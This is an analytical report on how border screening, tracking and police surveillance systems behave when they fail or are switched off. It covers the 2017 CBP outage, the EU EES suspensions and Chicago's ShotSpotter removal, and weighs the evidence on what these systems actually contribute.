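A system fails open if people pass unchecked while it is down, and fails closed if everyone has to wait. Plate readers fail open, because traffic keeps moving and stolen cars pass unrecorded. A passport desk fails closed if officers may not admit anyone until they have searched a database. An agency that uses a welfare risk score has to choose between paying unscored claims, some of which may be fraudulent, and holding them all, which leaves honest claimants without money.

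A system that fails closed stops everyone during an outage, which harms the people in the queue and the businesses that serve them, and they complain within the hour. Failing open lets people through unchecked and harms whoever the check was supposed to protect, but that person may not find out for months, or ever. Managers therefore hear much more during an outage from people who want the gates opened.

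In most fallback procedures, officers make a slower or weaker check. If they also write down who passed, the agency can run the names through the system once it is working again. By then a wanted person may have left the area, but the agency at least learns whom it missed.

### The American border outage of January 2017

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lost TECS, its main traveller screening system, for about four hours on the evening of 2 January 2017. TECS looks up travellers in government databases, and its failure had nothing to do with AI. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General reconstructed the outage in its *Review of CBP Information Technology System Outage of January 2, 2017* (2017).

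At 4:15 p.m. Eastern time, staff at CBP's monitoring centre saw TECS slow down. At 4:40 their software showed that it had recovered, but by 5:03 it was effectively down. Technicians restarted the servers, which didn't help. CBP had recently moved these searches from mainframes to new servers and had kept the mainframes as a fallback. At 8:22 the assistant commissioner in charge of IT ordered staff to switch back to the mainframes. By about 8:40 airports began to report that they could process passengers, and all of them were back online by 10:15.

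Nobody ordered the switch for more than three hours, and it then took about 18 minutes to show results. CBP's plan required an immediate switch if the new servers stopped responding. Staff held off because the servers at first seemed slow rather than unresponsive, and they expected a restart to fix them. That was reasonable at five o'clock, but by eight they had no good reason to keep waiting. With a time limit on restarts, staff would have known when to switch.

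At Miami airport alone, the outage significantly delayed more than 13,000 passengers on 109 flights. Staff struggled with crowding, heat and medical emergencies, and called in the city police. The inspector general was concerned that CBP's monitoring tracked its computers rather than passengers. The monitoring software reported a recovery 23 minutes before the system went down, so a count of people in the arrivals hall would have been a better alarm.

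The direct cause was an error-handling routine that sometimes failed to stop when the servers had too many searches to process, tying up computing power that other programs needed. CBP had tested a software change with 34 searches before installing it on 28 December. On the day of the outage, the servers handled 451,182 searches before the switch. On 20 December, the operating system's vendor had published a patch for a related fault, but the staff who tested the software learned of it only in February, from the inspector general's team.

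CBP's screening system failed again for several hours at the start of January 2018, and a third time in August 2019, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2020). The third outage lasted up to two and a half hours. HSToday reports that the fixes made after 2017 shortened it but did not prevent it. Smaller failures were common. FCW's *IT outages create headaches for CBP field workers* (2017) cites 99 outages and slowdowns between June 2016 and March 2017, totaling 277.3 hours, or nearly three hours each on average. An agency with that record should treat working without the system as a normal part of the job.

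### The British e-gates in May 2024

Britain's passport e-gates use AI facial recognition to compare travellers' faces with their passports and let them enter without speaking to an officer. Race and Austin (2024) report more than 270 gates at 15 air and rail ports.

Engineers detected a network fault at 7:44 p.m. on 7 May 2024. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, told Computer Weekly that it began its contingency response within six minutes. Officers checked passports by hand, and airports sent their own staff to help, according to Travel Tomorrow. The British response started far sooner than the American one, but it could not make up for the lost capacity. Long queues built up, and the gates stayed off until shortly after midnight.

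The facial recognition was probably not at fault. Belfast International has no e-gates, yet the airport said the failure had affected Border Force systems there too, according to Prolific North. Some police and immigration systems also had problems. The same outage could also limit the fallback, because an officer at a desk may need the same network as the gate to check a name against a watchlist.

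The Home Office said that border security was never compromised. That fits a system that failed closed, since everybody still had to see an officer, but outsiders have little way of checking the claim. After an earlier e-gate failure, in May 2023, the Home Office refused a request for information about what had happened. The Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on such refusals, upheld this one on law enforcement grounds (ICO (2024)). Keeping a border's weak points secret serves a real security purpose, but it also means that the public has to take the Home Office's word for how well its fallback worked.

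### An illustrative queue

A short outage can disrupt an airport for much of the day. In a hypothetical example, suppose 3,000 travellers arrive each hour. Officers and gates normally process up to 3,600 an hour, but officers working by hand manage only 1,200. If the system fails for two hours, 3,600 travellers will be waiting when it returns. If travellers keep arriving at the same rate, the airport can reduce the queue by at most 600 an hour, so clearing it will take at least six more hours.

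During the outage, the queue grows by 1,800 people an hour, so 3,600 are waiting when the system returns. The airport can then process 600 more people an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another six hours to clear. With *a* for arrivals per hour, *n* for the normal rate, *m* for the manual rate and *T* for the length of the outage in hours:

people waiting when the system returns = (*a* − *m*)*T*

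hours needed to clear the queue = (*a* − *m*)*T* / (*n* − *a*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Waiting when the system returns | Hours to clear | Entered unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3,600 | 6 | 0 |
| The outage lasts one hour | 1,800 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra staff raise the manual rate to 1,800 an hour | 2,400 | 4 | 0 |
| The normal rate is only 3,300 an hour | 3,600 | 12 | 0 |
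| Nobody passes until the system returns | 6,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Officers wave everybody through | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

Recovery time depends as much on the airport's spare capacity as on the outage itself. Lowering the normal rate by a twelfth, to 3,300 an hour, doubles the recovery time, even though that rate is enough on an ordinary day. The calculation assumes steady arrivals, so a real queue would clear sooner if the outage came just before a quiet night.

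Over the eight hours, travellers in the first scenario spend a total of 14,400 hours waiting. That total grows with the square of the outage's length, because a longer outage delays more people and delays them for longer. Ending the outage after one hour would cut the total to 3,600. By the same arithmetic, the three hours that CBP spent on restarts and other attempted fixes added much more waiting time than staff in the monitoring centre must have thought.

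### Suspending the EU's Entry/Exit System

European border authorities spent much of 2026 switching off part of the new Entry/Exit System (EES) because of queues. The EES records most short-stay visitors from outside the EU when they enter and leave the Schengen area, a group of 29 countries with a common outer border. It stores each visitor's passport details, fingerprints and facial image, and calculates how long they may stay. It normally takes machine learning to match faces, but only simple arithmetic to calculate the days.

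The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) sets the rules for suspending the EES. In a partial suspension, border guards still record each traveller's details and crossing but do not take fingerprints or a facial image. In a full suspension, they enter nothing in the EES.

For the first 180 days, from 12 October 2025, a country could use either kind at a crossing point if the technology failed or if exceptional traffic made the wait excessive. Within six hours of the start, it had to tell the European Commission and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central database, why and for how long. Guards also stamped every passport during this period, and if the EES had no record of a crossing, officials relied on the stamp. They had to ignore the system's automatic list of people who had overstayed, and could not decide against someone only because the EES had no record of them. Otherwise,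 travellers who crossed during an outage could have been penalised for a gap the authorities had created.

From 10 April 2026, countries could suspend only the biometric part, only because of queues, and for at most six hours at a time. They could use this power for 90 days, plus another 60 if fewer than 80% of the files created so far contained biometric data. It ran the full 150 days, until 6 September.

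The regulation does not say how long a wait must be to count as excessive. French border police at the port of Dover suspended the extra checks in May when waits passed two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *How the Electronic System Rollout Across Europe Will Impact Tourism* (2026). The EU rejected a request from airports and airlines for a general suspension that summer, though it acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots", according to Corry's *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (2026). Local suspensions became routine instead. The airline group Air France-KLM said that the system was switched off in Paris and Amsterdam whenever queues formed, and airports in Frankfurt, Brussels and Milan did the same, according to Antena 3's *Soluția simplă a aeroporturilor la problemele cu EES*, which relays a Politico report.

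Countries continued to suspend checks after the power to do so expired in September. Nine, including France, Germany and Italy, told the Commission that they would not enforce the checks in full while technical problems with the system remained. In some places, fingerprints and facial images never reached the central database. In others, guards could not open a traveller's existing file and had to register the person again. Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems*, citing The Sunday Times, says that Brussels agreed informally and set no apparent time limit. The nine countries were technically breaking EU law, but sources in Brussels said nobody would take them to court, according to Antena 3's *Sistemul biometric EES rămâne suspendat în unele ţări din UE*.

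This left less control over suspensions than before. Extending the old power would have kept its six-hour limit and the duty to report each use, but both lapsed with it. In October, European airports and airlines asked for a permanent right to suspend biometric registration when waits become excessive, saying that queues routinely exceeded two hours and sometimes reached five. Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* also cites a survey by the British travel association Abta, in which 87% of those who had used the system reported delays of under an hour. Both accounts can be true if the worst queues form at a few airports at peak times. Antena 3 reports that one small regional airport could receive 3,000 passengers in an hour but had only four booths for biometric checks. At that rate, each booth would have had to register a passenger about every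 five seconds.

Airports and airlines bear much of the burden but cannot order a suspension. In an open letter summarised in Invertour's *Alarma encendida por deficiencias en el sistema biométrico de entrada en Europa*, tourism groups point out that the ministries in charge of border checks are not the ones that oversee airports. The article gives January 2027 as the expected start of strict enforcement, although the EU had also meant to start it in September.

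The suspensions' effect on security is harder to measure. By September the EES held about 200 million records, and border guards had refused entry to some 70,000 people, or roughly one for every 2,900 records. Those refusals include people without a visa, whom a guard can turn away without taking a fingerprint. Biometric checks also let guards recognise someone who returns with a different passport, and during a partial suspension guards would probably miss many of those people. If the Commission published refusals for the hours with and without biometric checks, anyone could estimate how many were missed.

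### Spain's tracking bracelets

In Spain, a court can order electronic tracking for someone under a restraining order for domestic violence. The suspected aggressor and the victim each carry a GPS device, and the system alerts the authorities if the two get too close. About 4,500 bracelets were in use in September 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Spanish political storm over bracelet system to protect women from violence* (2025). Comparing a distance with a limit doesn't require AI, but a missed alert could lead to a victim's death.

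The trouble began when the contract moved from Telefónica to Vodafone between late 2023 and early 2024. The authorities could no longer access location records stored before the change, which courts need to decide whether a man has broken his restraining order. The equality ministry, the Ministerio de Igualdad, says the problem affected reports to the courts for several months and was over before the end of 2024. Judges provisionally dismissed some cases and reopened them once the reports were available.

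The public learned of the problem only in September 2025, from the prosecutors' annual report, which mentioned a "potential lack of protection for victims", according to Ara. The prosecutors' office, the Fiscalía General del Estado, then issued a clarification, *Aclaraciones de la Fiscalía sobre los dispositivos de control a agresores* (2025), which states that the devices had worked and the victims had been protected at all times. Both statements can be true if live alerts kept working while the archive was inaccessible. Even so, a woman had reason to feel less protected if a court had dismissed her complaint for lack of records.

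Live alerts can fail too. A feminist campaign group, citing the prosecutors' report, lists lost signals, location errors, battery problems and undetected tampering (Fórum de Política Feminista's *FPF ANTE LOS FALLOS DE LOS DISPOSITIVOS TELEMATICOS DE SEGURIDAD* (2025)). These faults are dangerous because they stop alerts without any visible sign. If no alert arrives, the man may be far away or his bracelet may have stopped transmitting. A control room can tell the difference if each device reports at fixed intervals and staff treat a missing report as an alarm. Staff will then get false alarms from tunnels and flat batteries, and the control room will need enough people to follow them up.

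The ministry had also said there were no reported incidents with the devices in 2025. On 11 November that year, the tracking system had an incident described in the parliamentary record as a one-off, and eight days later the equality minister appeared before a committee to explain it (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025).

### Rehearsing an outage

An agency can learn much of this by switching a system off for a few hours, on a day it chooses, and working without it. It would first learn whether its fallback exists. CBP's plans named a second data centre for its old mainframes, but the agency had not renewed the mainframe licences there. Staff estimated that it would take three to four weeks to get that site working if the main one failed. In 2013 the inspector general had recommended full tests of switching essential systems to their backups, which would have exposed this gap, but the department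 had rejected the recommendation.

A rehearsal also shows how long people take to act. Observers can note when an officer first sees a problem, when somebody with authority hears about it and when that person orders the switch. For a fair measurement, the staff on shift should not know the exact time in advance. The rehearsal should cut the network as well as the main system, since a fallback that needs the same network would fail in an outage like the British one.

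A border agency can measure the manual rate without causing a queue. It can have a few desks work by hand on a quiet morning, count the travellers they process and put the result into the formula above. The rate may be lower than managers expect if staff seldom work by hand. Afterwards, staff should enter their paper records and run them through the restored system. The number of matches they missed directly measures what the system adds to the manual check, although one morning may be too short to catch rare matches.

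Some systems cannot safely be switched off for practice. Staff should not disable a bracelet that protects a woman at risk, but they can test spare devices by draining a battery or walking out of range, and time the control room's response. An agency may also refuse exercises that are safe enough because it fears the disruption. It then has no evidence that it could comply if a court or council ordered the system off the next day.

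## What changes after a system is shut down

A shutdown rehearsal shows how an agency copes without its system for a few hours. A permanent shutdown provides months of evidence, but only if researchers estimate what would have happened had the system stayed on and compare the two. Police forces, suppliers and campaigners often quote figures without making this comparison.

### Cases a tool "helped" to solve

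By November 2026, San Diego's police had counted 941 cases that their plate readers helped to solve. The published count doesn't measure how many of these cases would have gone unsolved without the readers, because "helped" can mean that a reader supplied the only lead or that it confirmed where a car was after a witness had already named the driver. If detectives would have solved 80% of the cases anyway, the readers accounted for about 188 of them, compared with about 659 if detectives would have solved only 30%.

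Even in the police chief's best example, the Rancho Peñasquitos burglary, nobody knows whether the case would have gone unsolved without the plate readers. The resident had written down the car's plate number, so officers could have looked up its registered owner without any cameras, though that might have led nowhere, for instance if the owner had moved. The readers certainly made the search faster, and speed probably mattered for recovering the stolen property.

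The department's figure is a running total, so it would have kept growing even if the readers had become less useful. It also leaves out the searches that led nowhere and the arrests of two men who say the readers led police to arrest them wrongly.

San Diego could use records it already has to better estimate how many cases depended on the system. Officers had to enter a case number for every search, so an auditor could draw 100 of the 941 cases at random and check what other leads the detectives had when they searched. The auditor would have to make some debatable judgements about whether those leads would have been enough.

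### Subtracting what would have changed anyway

Comparing a city before and after a shutdown is better than counting assisted cases, but crime rises and falls for many reasons. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing the changes that would have happened anyway. It takes the change in the place that removed the system and subtracts the change over the same period in comparable places that did not:

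estimated effect = (after − before, where the system was removed) − (after − before, in comparable places)

In a hypothetical example, police in a city that removed its plate readers solved 20% of car thefts in the year before the removal and 17% in the year after. In similar cities that kept their readers, the share fell from 19% to 18%. The drop was 3 percentage points in the first city and 1 point in the others, so the estimated effect of the removal is a drop of 2 points. If the city has 1,000 car thefts a year, that is about 20 fewer solved thefts.

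The two groups can have different crime rates, but those rates need to have been moving in the same direction for the comparison cities to show what would have happened without the shutdown. Researchers usually check this by looking at earlier years. If the gap between the groups was already widening before the shutdown, the estimated effect of the shutdown will wrongly include that earlier trend.

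Three other things can make the estimate wrong. The city may have changed something else at the same time, such as the number of detectives. The shutdown may also affect the comparison cities, because neighbouring police forces that used to search the city's plate records lose access to them too. Finally, the number of solved thefts can easily vary by a dozen or more in a year by chance, which makes an effect of 20 hard to detect in one city. Researchers could get a firmer answer by combining data from several of the American cities that removed plate readers in 2025 and 2026.

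### Crime in Chicago after September 2024

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors on 22 September 2024, after the mayor let the contract expire against the wishes of most of the council. The sensors had covered 12 police districts on the South and West Sides but none on the North Side or downtown. Opponents of the shutdown warned that gun violence would rise sharply.

Rob Vargas, a sociologist who leads the UChicago Justice Project, compared crime in the police beats (patrol areas) that had lost their sensors with crime citywide. WTTW News reported his results for the first half of 2025 in *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025) and extended them to the first anniversary of the removal in *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025). The response times in the table come from the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*,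 except those in the first row for beats without sensors, which come from the supplier's reading of the project's data.

| Measure and period | Beats that lost sensors | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 minutes faster | 2.04 minutes faster (beats without sensors) | 2.18 minutes faster |
| Response time, first nine months of 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster (beats without sensors) | 1.26 minutes faster |
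| Violent crime, first half of 2024 and 2025 | −17.8% | −17.7% (whole city) | −0.1 points |
| Homicides, first half of 2024 and 2025 | −37.5% | −30% (whole city) | −7.5 points |
| Violent crime, 1 January to 22 September | −11.3% | −11% (whole city) | −0.3 points |
| Homicides, 1 January to 22 September | −32% | −28% (whole city) | −4 points |

In the Chicago police beats that lost their sensors, violent crime fell by almost exactly as much as it did citywide, and homicides fell by slightly more than they did citywide. The city recorded 416 murders in 2025, down from 587 in 2024 and the fewest since 1965, according to ABC7 Chicago's *In 2025, Chicago had fewest murders recorded since 1960s*.

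The difference in homicides is weak evidence that the shutdown made anyone safer. If the former sensor beats had 300 homicides in the earlier period, a difference of 4 percentage points would be 12 deaths, and chance commonly moves a count of 300 by about 17. The citywide figures also include the beats that lost sensors, so the two groups being compared overlap. Other policies also differed between neighbourhoods. Chicago had expanded a programme that trains residents as "peacekeepers" to defuse conflicts, and homicides fell by 63% in the beats where the peacekeepers worked.

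SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, pointed out in *Chicago's Recent Crime Trends* that violent crime was falling across the country, including in cities that had changed nothing. That is a fair objection to the claim that removing the sensors reduced crime. But the national decline doesn't explain why the predicted surge after their removal didn't appear, because a surge would have shown up as a gap between the two groups of beats. A small increase, such as 3% in homicides, could still go undetected in these figures.

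### Did police reach other emergencies sooner?

In May 2026, Vargas published a second analysis, which found that response times to Priority 1 emergency calls, the most serious kind, had fallen by 4.2 minutes in the beats that lost sensors. He told WTTW that ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time on "wild goose chases" (WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026)).

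SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, replied in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. He has a commercial interest, but several of his objections are good. The first is that the headline improvement of 4.2 minutes is not a difference-in-differences estimate. Response times also improved by about two minutes in beats that never had sensors, so at most 2.18 of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown.

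Clark's second objection is that the six months before the shutdown ran from spring to the end of summer, while the six months after it were mostly winter, when there is less crime. He used the project's own monthly data to compare the two groups of beats. From April to June 2024, police were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower in the beats with sensors. From July to September there was almost no difference. In October and November, police were about half a minute faster in the beats that had lost sensors, and from December to February they were more than two minutes faster.

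Clark describes this as a seasonal pattern, with sensor beats slower throughout the summer. His figures for July and August do not fit that description, and they do not fit the Justice Project's explanation well either. If the alerts had been tying up officers, the gap should have opened as soon as the alerts stopped, but it had already closed by July and did not become large until December. One winter of data is not enough to separate the effect of the season from the effect of the shutdown.

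The project also compared the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024, which largely avoids this problem. The difference was 1.26 minutes, less than a third of the headline figure. Clark had said that comparing one winter with the previous one would show almost no effect. The project compared different months, so its result does not quite test his claim, but a gap remained when the seasons matched.

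Clark also objected that the analysis left out calls about gunshots. Vargas said the police data did not always show whether a report had come from a sensor or a caller, so he could not compare the two. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable for testing whether officers reached other emergencies sooner, but it means the analysis cannot show whether they now reach shootings later, which is what supporters of the sensors care about most. Publishing the results both with and without those calls, as Clark suggested, would have been better.

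Last, Clark called the comparison beats unsuitable because areas such as Lincoln Park have far less violence than the South and West Sides. Different levels of violence do not by themselves invalidate the comparison, but a citywide fall in crime may affect the two areas differently. When violence drops, officers in the most violent districts gain the most free time, with or without sensors, and this could account for the whole 1.26-minute difference.

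Some local results are too large to come from removing the sensors alone. In six of the eight beats in the 10th Ward, on the Southeast Side, response times fell by an average of 8.5 minutes. The sensors had produced roughly ten alerts a day in each police district. Ten fewer alerts a day across a whole district would hardly save 8.5 minutes on every serious call, so something else probably changed there.

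The response-time data are also incomplete. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that officers recorded their arrival times for only 56.6% of dispatched calls in 2024 and 59.6% in 2025. In a 2021 legal settlement, the city had promised its best efforts to reach 80% within three years. Calls without a recorded arrival may differ from the rest, so better recording can change the average even if actual response times stay the same. The 3-point increase represents about 5% of the calls with a recorded arrival in 2025. If those arrivals were 10 minutes quicker than the others, they would lower the average by half a minute. This would distort the comparison only if recording improved more in one group of beats than the other, which the inspector general's citywide figures can't show.

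Politicians were not careful enough in interpreting the data. Mayor Brandon Johnson called the analysis proof that the city was doing what works. Brian Hopkins, who chairs the council's public safety committee, said there was no proof of any connection, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Vargas's later testimony to the committee was closer to Hopkins's view than to the mayor's: "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers" (WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*).

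### What happened when the sensors went on

Better evidence for the link comes from the years when Chicago was installing the sensors. Economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used difference-in-differences to compare districts that had just received ShotSpotter with districts that had not. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025) reports their finding that in districts with ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to Priority 1 emergency calls, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

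Topper put the delay at about two minutes in an interview quoted in *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (Miller, 2024). He said the department was short of officers and the alerts drew them away from callers. The estimate of later arrivals has the same weakness as the Justice Project's, because officers recorded their arrival for fewer than half of calls from 2017 to 2021. The estimate of the delay in sending officers does not depend on those records.

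VerBruggen, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the burden was large. The alerts took about 75 hours of officers' time a day, or roughly 12 minutes a month for each officer. But this average doesn't show the strain during busy hours. When every car in a district is already out, one extra job creates a queue. Consistent with this, Topper and Ferrazares found the longest delays when few officers were available or alerts were most frequent.

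The two studies, one of the sensors being turned on and the other of their being turned off, had consistent results. Together, they make it more likely than not that the alerts slowed the response to other emergencies in Chicago, probably by a minute or two. The Justice Project's analysis alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

ShotSpotter's sensors did help officers find the scene of reported gunfire. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, criminologist Eric Piza describes the Northeastern University study he led, which compared areas that had ShotSpotter with similar areas that did not. Chicago officers responding to an alert stopped closer to the reported gunfire than those responding to an emergency call. They also recovered more guns, but this did not lead to fewer shootings or more solved cases. The team could compare reporting times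 only in Kansas City, where the alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the first emergency call.

Detroit offers a better comparison group. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, a study in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, compares neighbourhoods that got sensors in March 2021 with others that got them in October 2022. Since the city chose both groups for coverage, they should be more alike than Chicago's South Side and Lincoln Park. Researchers who analysed the first Detroit deployment told BridgeDetroit that they found no difference in officers' response times. Of 5,853 alerts, 798 led to the recovery of a gun and two to an arrest. Wong, one of the researchers, cautioned against judging the system by its arrests.

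Detroit's result suggests that other cities may not gain or lose what Chicago did. Findings from big cities also may not apply elsewhere, and *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) notes that most evaluations come from large urban forces. Studies of installation may not predict the effects of removal exactly. In Kansas City and St. Louis, residents reported fewer gunshots after the sensors arrived, perhaps because they assumed the police already knew. If residents do not start calling again once a system is gone, the police will learn of fewer gunshots than they did before they bought it.

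### The estimate of 85 lives a year

Shortly before the shutdown, researchers at the University of Chicago's Crime Lab published the strongest argument for keeping the ShotSpotter sensors. They compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, where the neighbourhoods should be similar. After the system went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, against an overall death rate of 17%. Across the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year.

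The researchers put the chance that the technology saved that many lives at "roughly speaking" three in four. The newspaper's editorial board quoted the figure in an article headlined *Chicago must keep ShotSpotter. The data leaves no doubt*. A three-in-four chance is suggestive, but well below the confidence researchers normally want to call an effect established.

Judging by police records, 85 lives saved a year looks too high. Type Investigations (2024), with the local paper *South Side Weekly*, found that officers aided 498 gunshot victims after ShotSpotter alerts between December 2020 and May 2024, or about 140 a year. For the sensors to have saved 85 people a year, well over half of those victims would have to have survived because of the alert. In all but 30 of the 498 cases, someone had also called 911. The sensors might also have saved people who got no first aid from an officer,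 for example by helping police direct an ambulance to the right street, but the city never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics.

Piza's results also conflict with the estimate of 85 lives a year, which is about seven for each of the 12 districts. According to VerBruggen, Piza's team estimated ShotSpotter's effect on each district at between 0.7 fewer fatal shootings and 2.5 more.

ShotSpotter's sensors could help shooting victims only when they detected the gunfire. Type Investigations compared alerts with outdoor shootings from January 2023 to August 2024 and found that about 30% of the shootings that hit somebody had no alert, even when it counted any alert within half a mile and an hour. The police's own list put the figure at 41%, but it covered all shootings, including those indoors, which the sensors are not designed to detect. The contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of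 outdoor gunfire, with exceptions for silencers and small calibres. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, called the analysis selective and misleading, and said the police had never found it in breach. Few outsiders could settle the dispute because the company owns the sensor data under its contract with Chicago.

The shutdown allows a better test of the Crime Lab's estimate. If the sensors caused the 4-point gap at the district boundaries, the gap should have closed after September 2024. The lab published its code, so other researchers could repeat the calculation with newer shootings. Citywide totals cannot replace that test. From 2024 to 2025, the number of people shot fell by 34% and murders fell by 29%, which might mean that shootings became slightly deadlier, but some murders do not involve a gun and a difference this small could easily be chance.

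The sensors may have been worth their price even if they saved far fewer than 85 people. American transport planners value preventing one death at almost $14 million, and Chicago was paying about $9 million a year. VerBruggen argues that by this standard saving even one life a year might justify the expense, and no study could detect an effect that small. The sensors may therefore have saved lives even if studies find no measurable effect.

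However, the city could have spent the money on something else. VerBruggen puts the cost of one more police officer at $100,000 to $200,000 a year and cites an estimate that each prevents 0.1 homicides. On those figures, $9 million would pay for 45 to 90 officers, who would prevent between four and nine homicides. The sensors would have to save about that many people, not just one, to be the better purchase.

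On the day of the shutdown, the Chicago mayor's office began looking for a replacement that could detect incidents with 95% accuracy. Eight companies submitted proposals, but by June 2026 the city had not chosen one.

### Unsolved crimes and interrupted work

Many residents find a single victim's case more persuasive than any of these comparisons. Peter Chico, the council member for the 10th Ward and a former police officer, told the committee that people in his ward were being left to die in the street because nobody who heard the shots had called. The news site CWB Chicago kept a list of shooting victims in areas that used to have sensors whom it thought an alert could have helped. The list had 55 entries by October 2025. Some victims had been found without any emergency call, and in other cases callers had given a wrong or vague location.

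Vargas said the list was not a valid way to measure the effect of the shutdown. CWB's managing partner, Tim Hecke, replied that Vargas had measured crime, while the list was about reaching victims sooner when nobody reports a shooting. Hecke is right that these are different questions, but neither his list nor response times for other calls show whether the sensors helped responders reach such victims sooner. The list includes people whose shooting the sensors might have missed, and there is no matching list from the years when the sensors were on. It also leaves out people who were helped sooner because officers were not out checking an alert, and who have no reason to know that the shutdown helped them.

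After El Cerrito, California, and Framingham, Massachusetts, removed their license plate readers in 2026, people cited individual unsolved crimes as the harm caused by the removal. A single case can show how a reader might have helped, particularly if police know the suspect took a road where one used to stand, but it can't show how often that happens.

Suppose police in a small city used to solve four out of ten burglaries with plate readers and now solve three out of ten without them. Removing the readers leaves seven burglaries unsolved instead of six, but nobody can tell which of the seven would have been solved. A newspaper could blame the removal for any of them, and would be wrong six times out of seven. To find out whether the removal left an extra burglary unsolved, the city needs the share of burglaries it solved in earlier years and the same figures from its neighbours.

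An agency's description of interrupted work is also limited evidence of a shutdown's effects. In 2020, the Dutch tax authority switched off its database of fraud signals, which staff used to record suspicions about taxpayers, and said that it could no longer do some of its work. This statement helps show which tasks relied on the database. To measure the effect of losing it, the authority would also have to know how much fraud those tasks used to uncover, how much of it staff still found by other means, and how many honest people the signals had led them to investigate.

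### Gains that crime figures miss

Shutting down a surveillance system may also prevent some wrongful stops, searches and arrests, which don't appear in crime statistics. Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used ShotSpotter alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. The city will pay another $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with murder in 2020 based on an alert.

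Neither the Justice Project nor the studies by Piza and Topper measured whether wrongful stops fell after the shutdown. Vargas used records of investigatory stops to identify crime hotspots, and a researcher could use the same kind of records to compare the change in stops in the beats that lost sensors with the change elsewhere. Because some stops are justified, a drop in stops would not be enough to show a gain. The researcher should also look at how many stops found no weapon and led to no charge.

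Plate readers are harder to study this way. The Institute for Justice found only 27 wrongful stops in the whole country, far too few to compare one city before and after a shutdown. A police force could produce a proper count by recording, for each stop that followed an alert, whether the car was actually stolen or the driver wanted. It would have to start while the cameras were still on, because the rate of wrongful stops before the shutdown can't be collected afterwards.

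## How dependence changes the decision to stop

An agency that learns its system does more harm than good may still keep it on, because switching it off would cause problems of its own. Dependence is the degree to which an agency can no longer do a task acceptably without the system. It can grow for as long as the system runs, so a shutdown that would have caused only minor disruption in the first year may cause a crisis by the fifth.

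### Where dependence comes from

Lost manual skill is the oldest explanation of how dependence changes the decision to stop. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people who only monitor an automatic process lose the skills they need to take it over, which they usually have to do when something has already gone wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, and there is much less evidence from policing and border control. When Britain's e-gates failed in 2024, officers could still check passports by hand, though more slowly. Detectives who have always had plate readers may get less practice at finding witnesses, but a police force could confirm this only by comparing them with detectives who work without the readers.

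An agency may also depend on surveillance software because nobody is free to do the work by hand. It could plausibly have cut staff because the software does their work, and it would then need months to recruit and train replacements. Software that covers for vacancies can create much the same dependence. In New Orleans, one of the better documented cases, the staff shortage came before the cameras. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded Project NOLA, the nonprofit that runs the city's private camera network. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), he recalls that the police were severely understaffed after Hurricane Katrina and that he saw cameras as a "force multiplier".

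Procedures built around a system are easier to document. Atlanta's police chief told his city council in November 2026 that more than 62% of the year's homicide arrests had a link to plate readers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*. That suggests detectives now routinely search plate-reader data in homicide cases. Like San Diego's count of "helped" cases, the figure doesn't show how many cases detectives would have failed to solve without the readers.

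Police chiefs also tend to describe their reliance on surveillance technology when somebody proposes to limit it. WVXU's *Police tout use of surveillance tech as Council considers restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026, while Cincinnati's council was considering restrictions, the interim chief called the technology "extremely important to us" and credited it with helping to bring homicides to a near-record low. Murders also fell in Chicago after it switched off its gunshot sensors, so a low murder count is weak evidence of dependence. The Dutch tax authority's account of its interrupted work is better evidence because the authority had turned off its fraud database.

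Reliance on one supplier varies a lot by technology. Reno and Syracuse turned to Axon when they gave up Flock's plate readers, and Cincinnati buys its readers from two companies, Axon for patrol cars and Motorola for fixed sites. New Orleans would find it harder to replace Project NOLA. Lagarde says that his cameras capture faces clearly at 700 feet and the city's at up to about 25. He says the city might have to replace all of its cameras to match his. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Government Technology's *New Orleans Considers Expanding Use of Facial Recognition Tech* reports that city officials also found their cameras of little use for facial recognition. Weak exit terms in a contract make such dependence worse.

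Fear of blame can also discourage politicians from ending a system. A politician who ends one can expect opponents to bring up the next crime it might have solved, while one who leaves it on seldom has to answer for a wrongful police stop. Many public statements support this, such as the San Diego mayor's warning about making life easier for criminals. It is much harder to show that fear changed a vote, because politicians rarely admit it.

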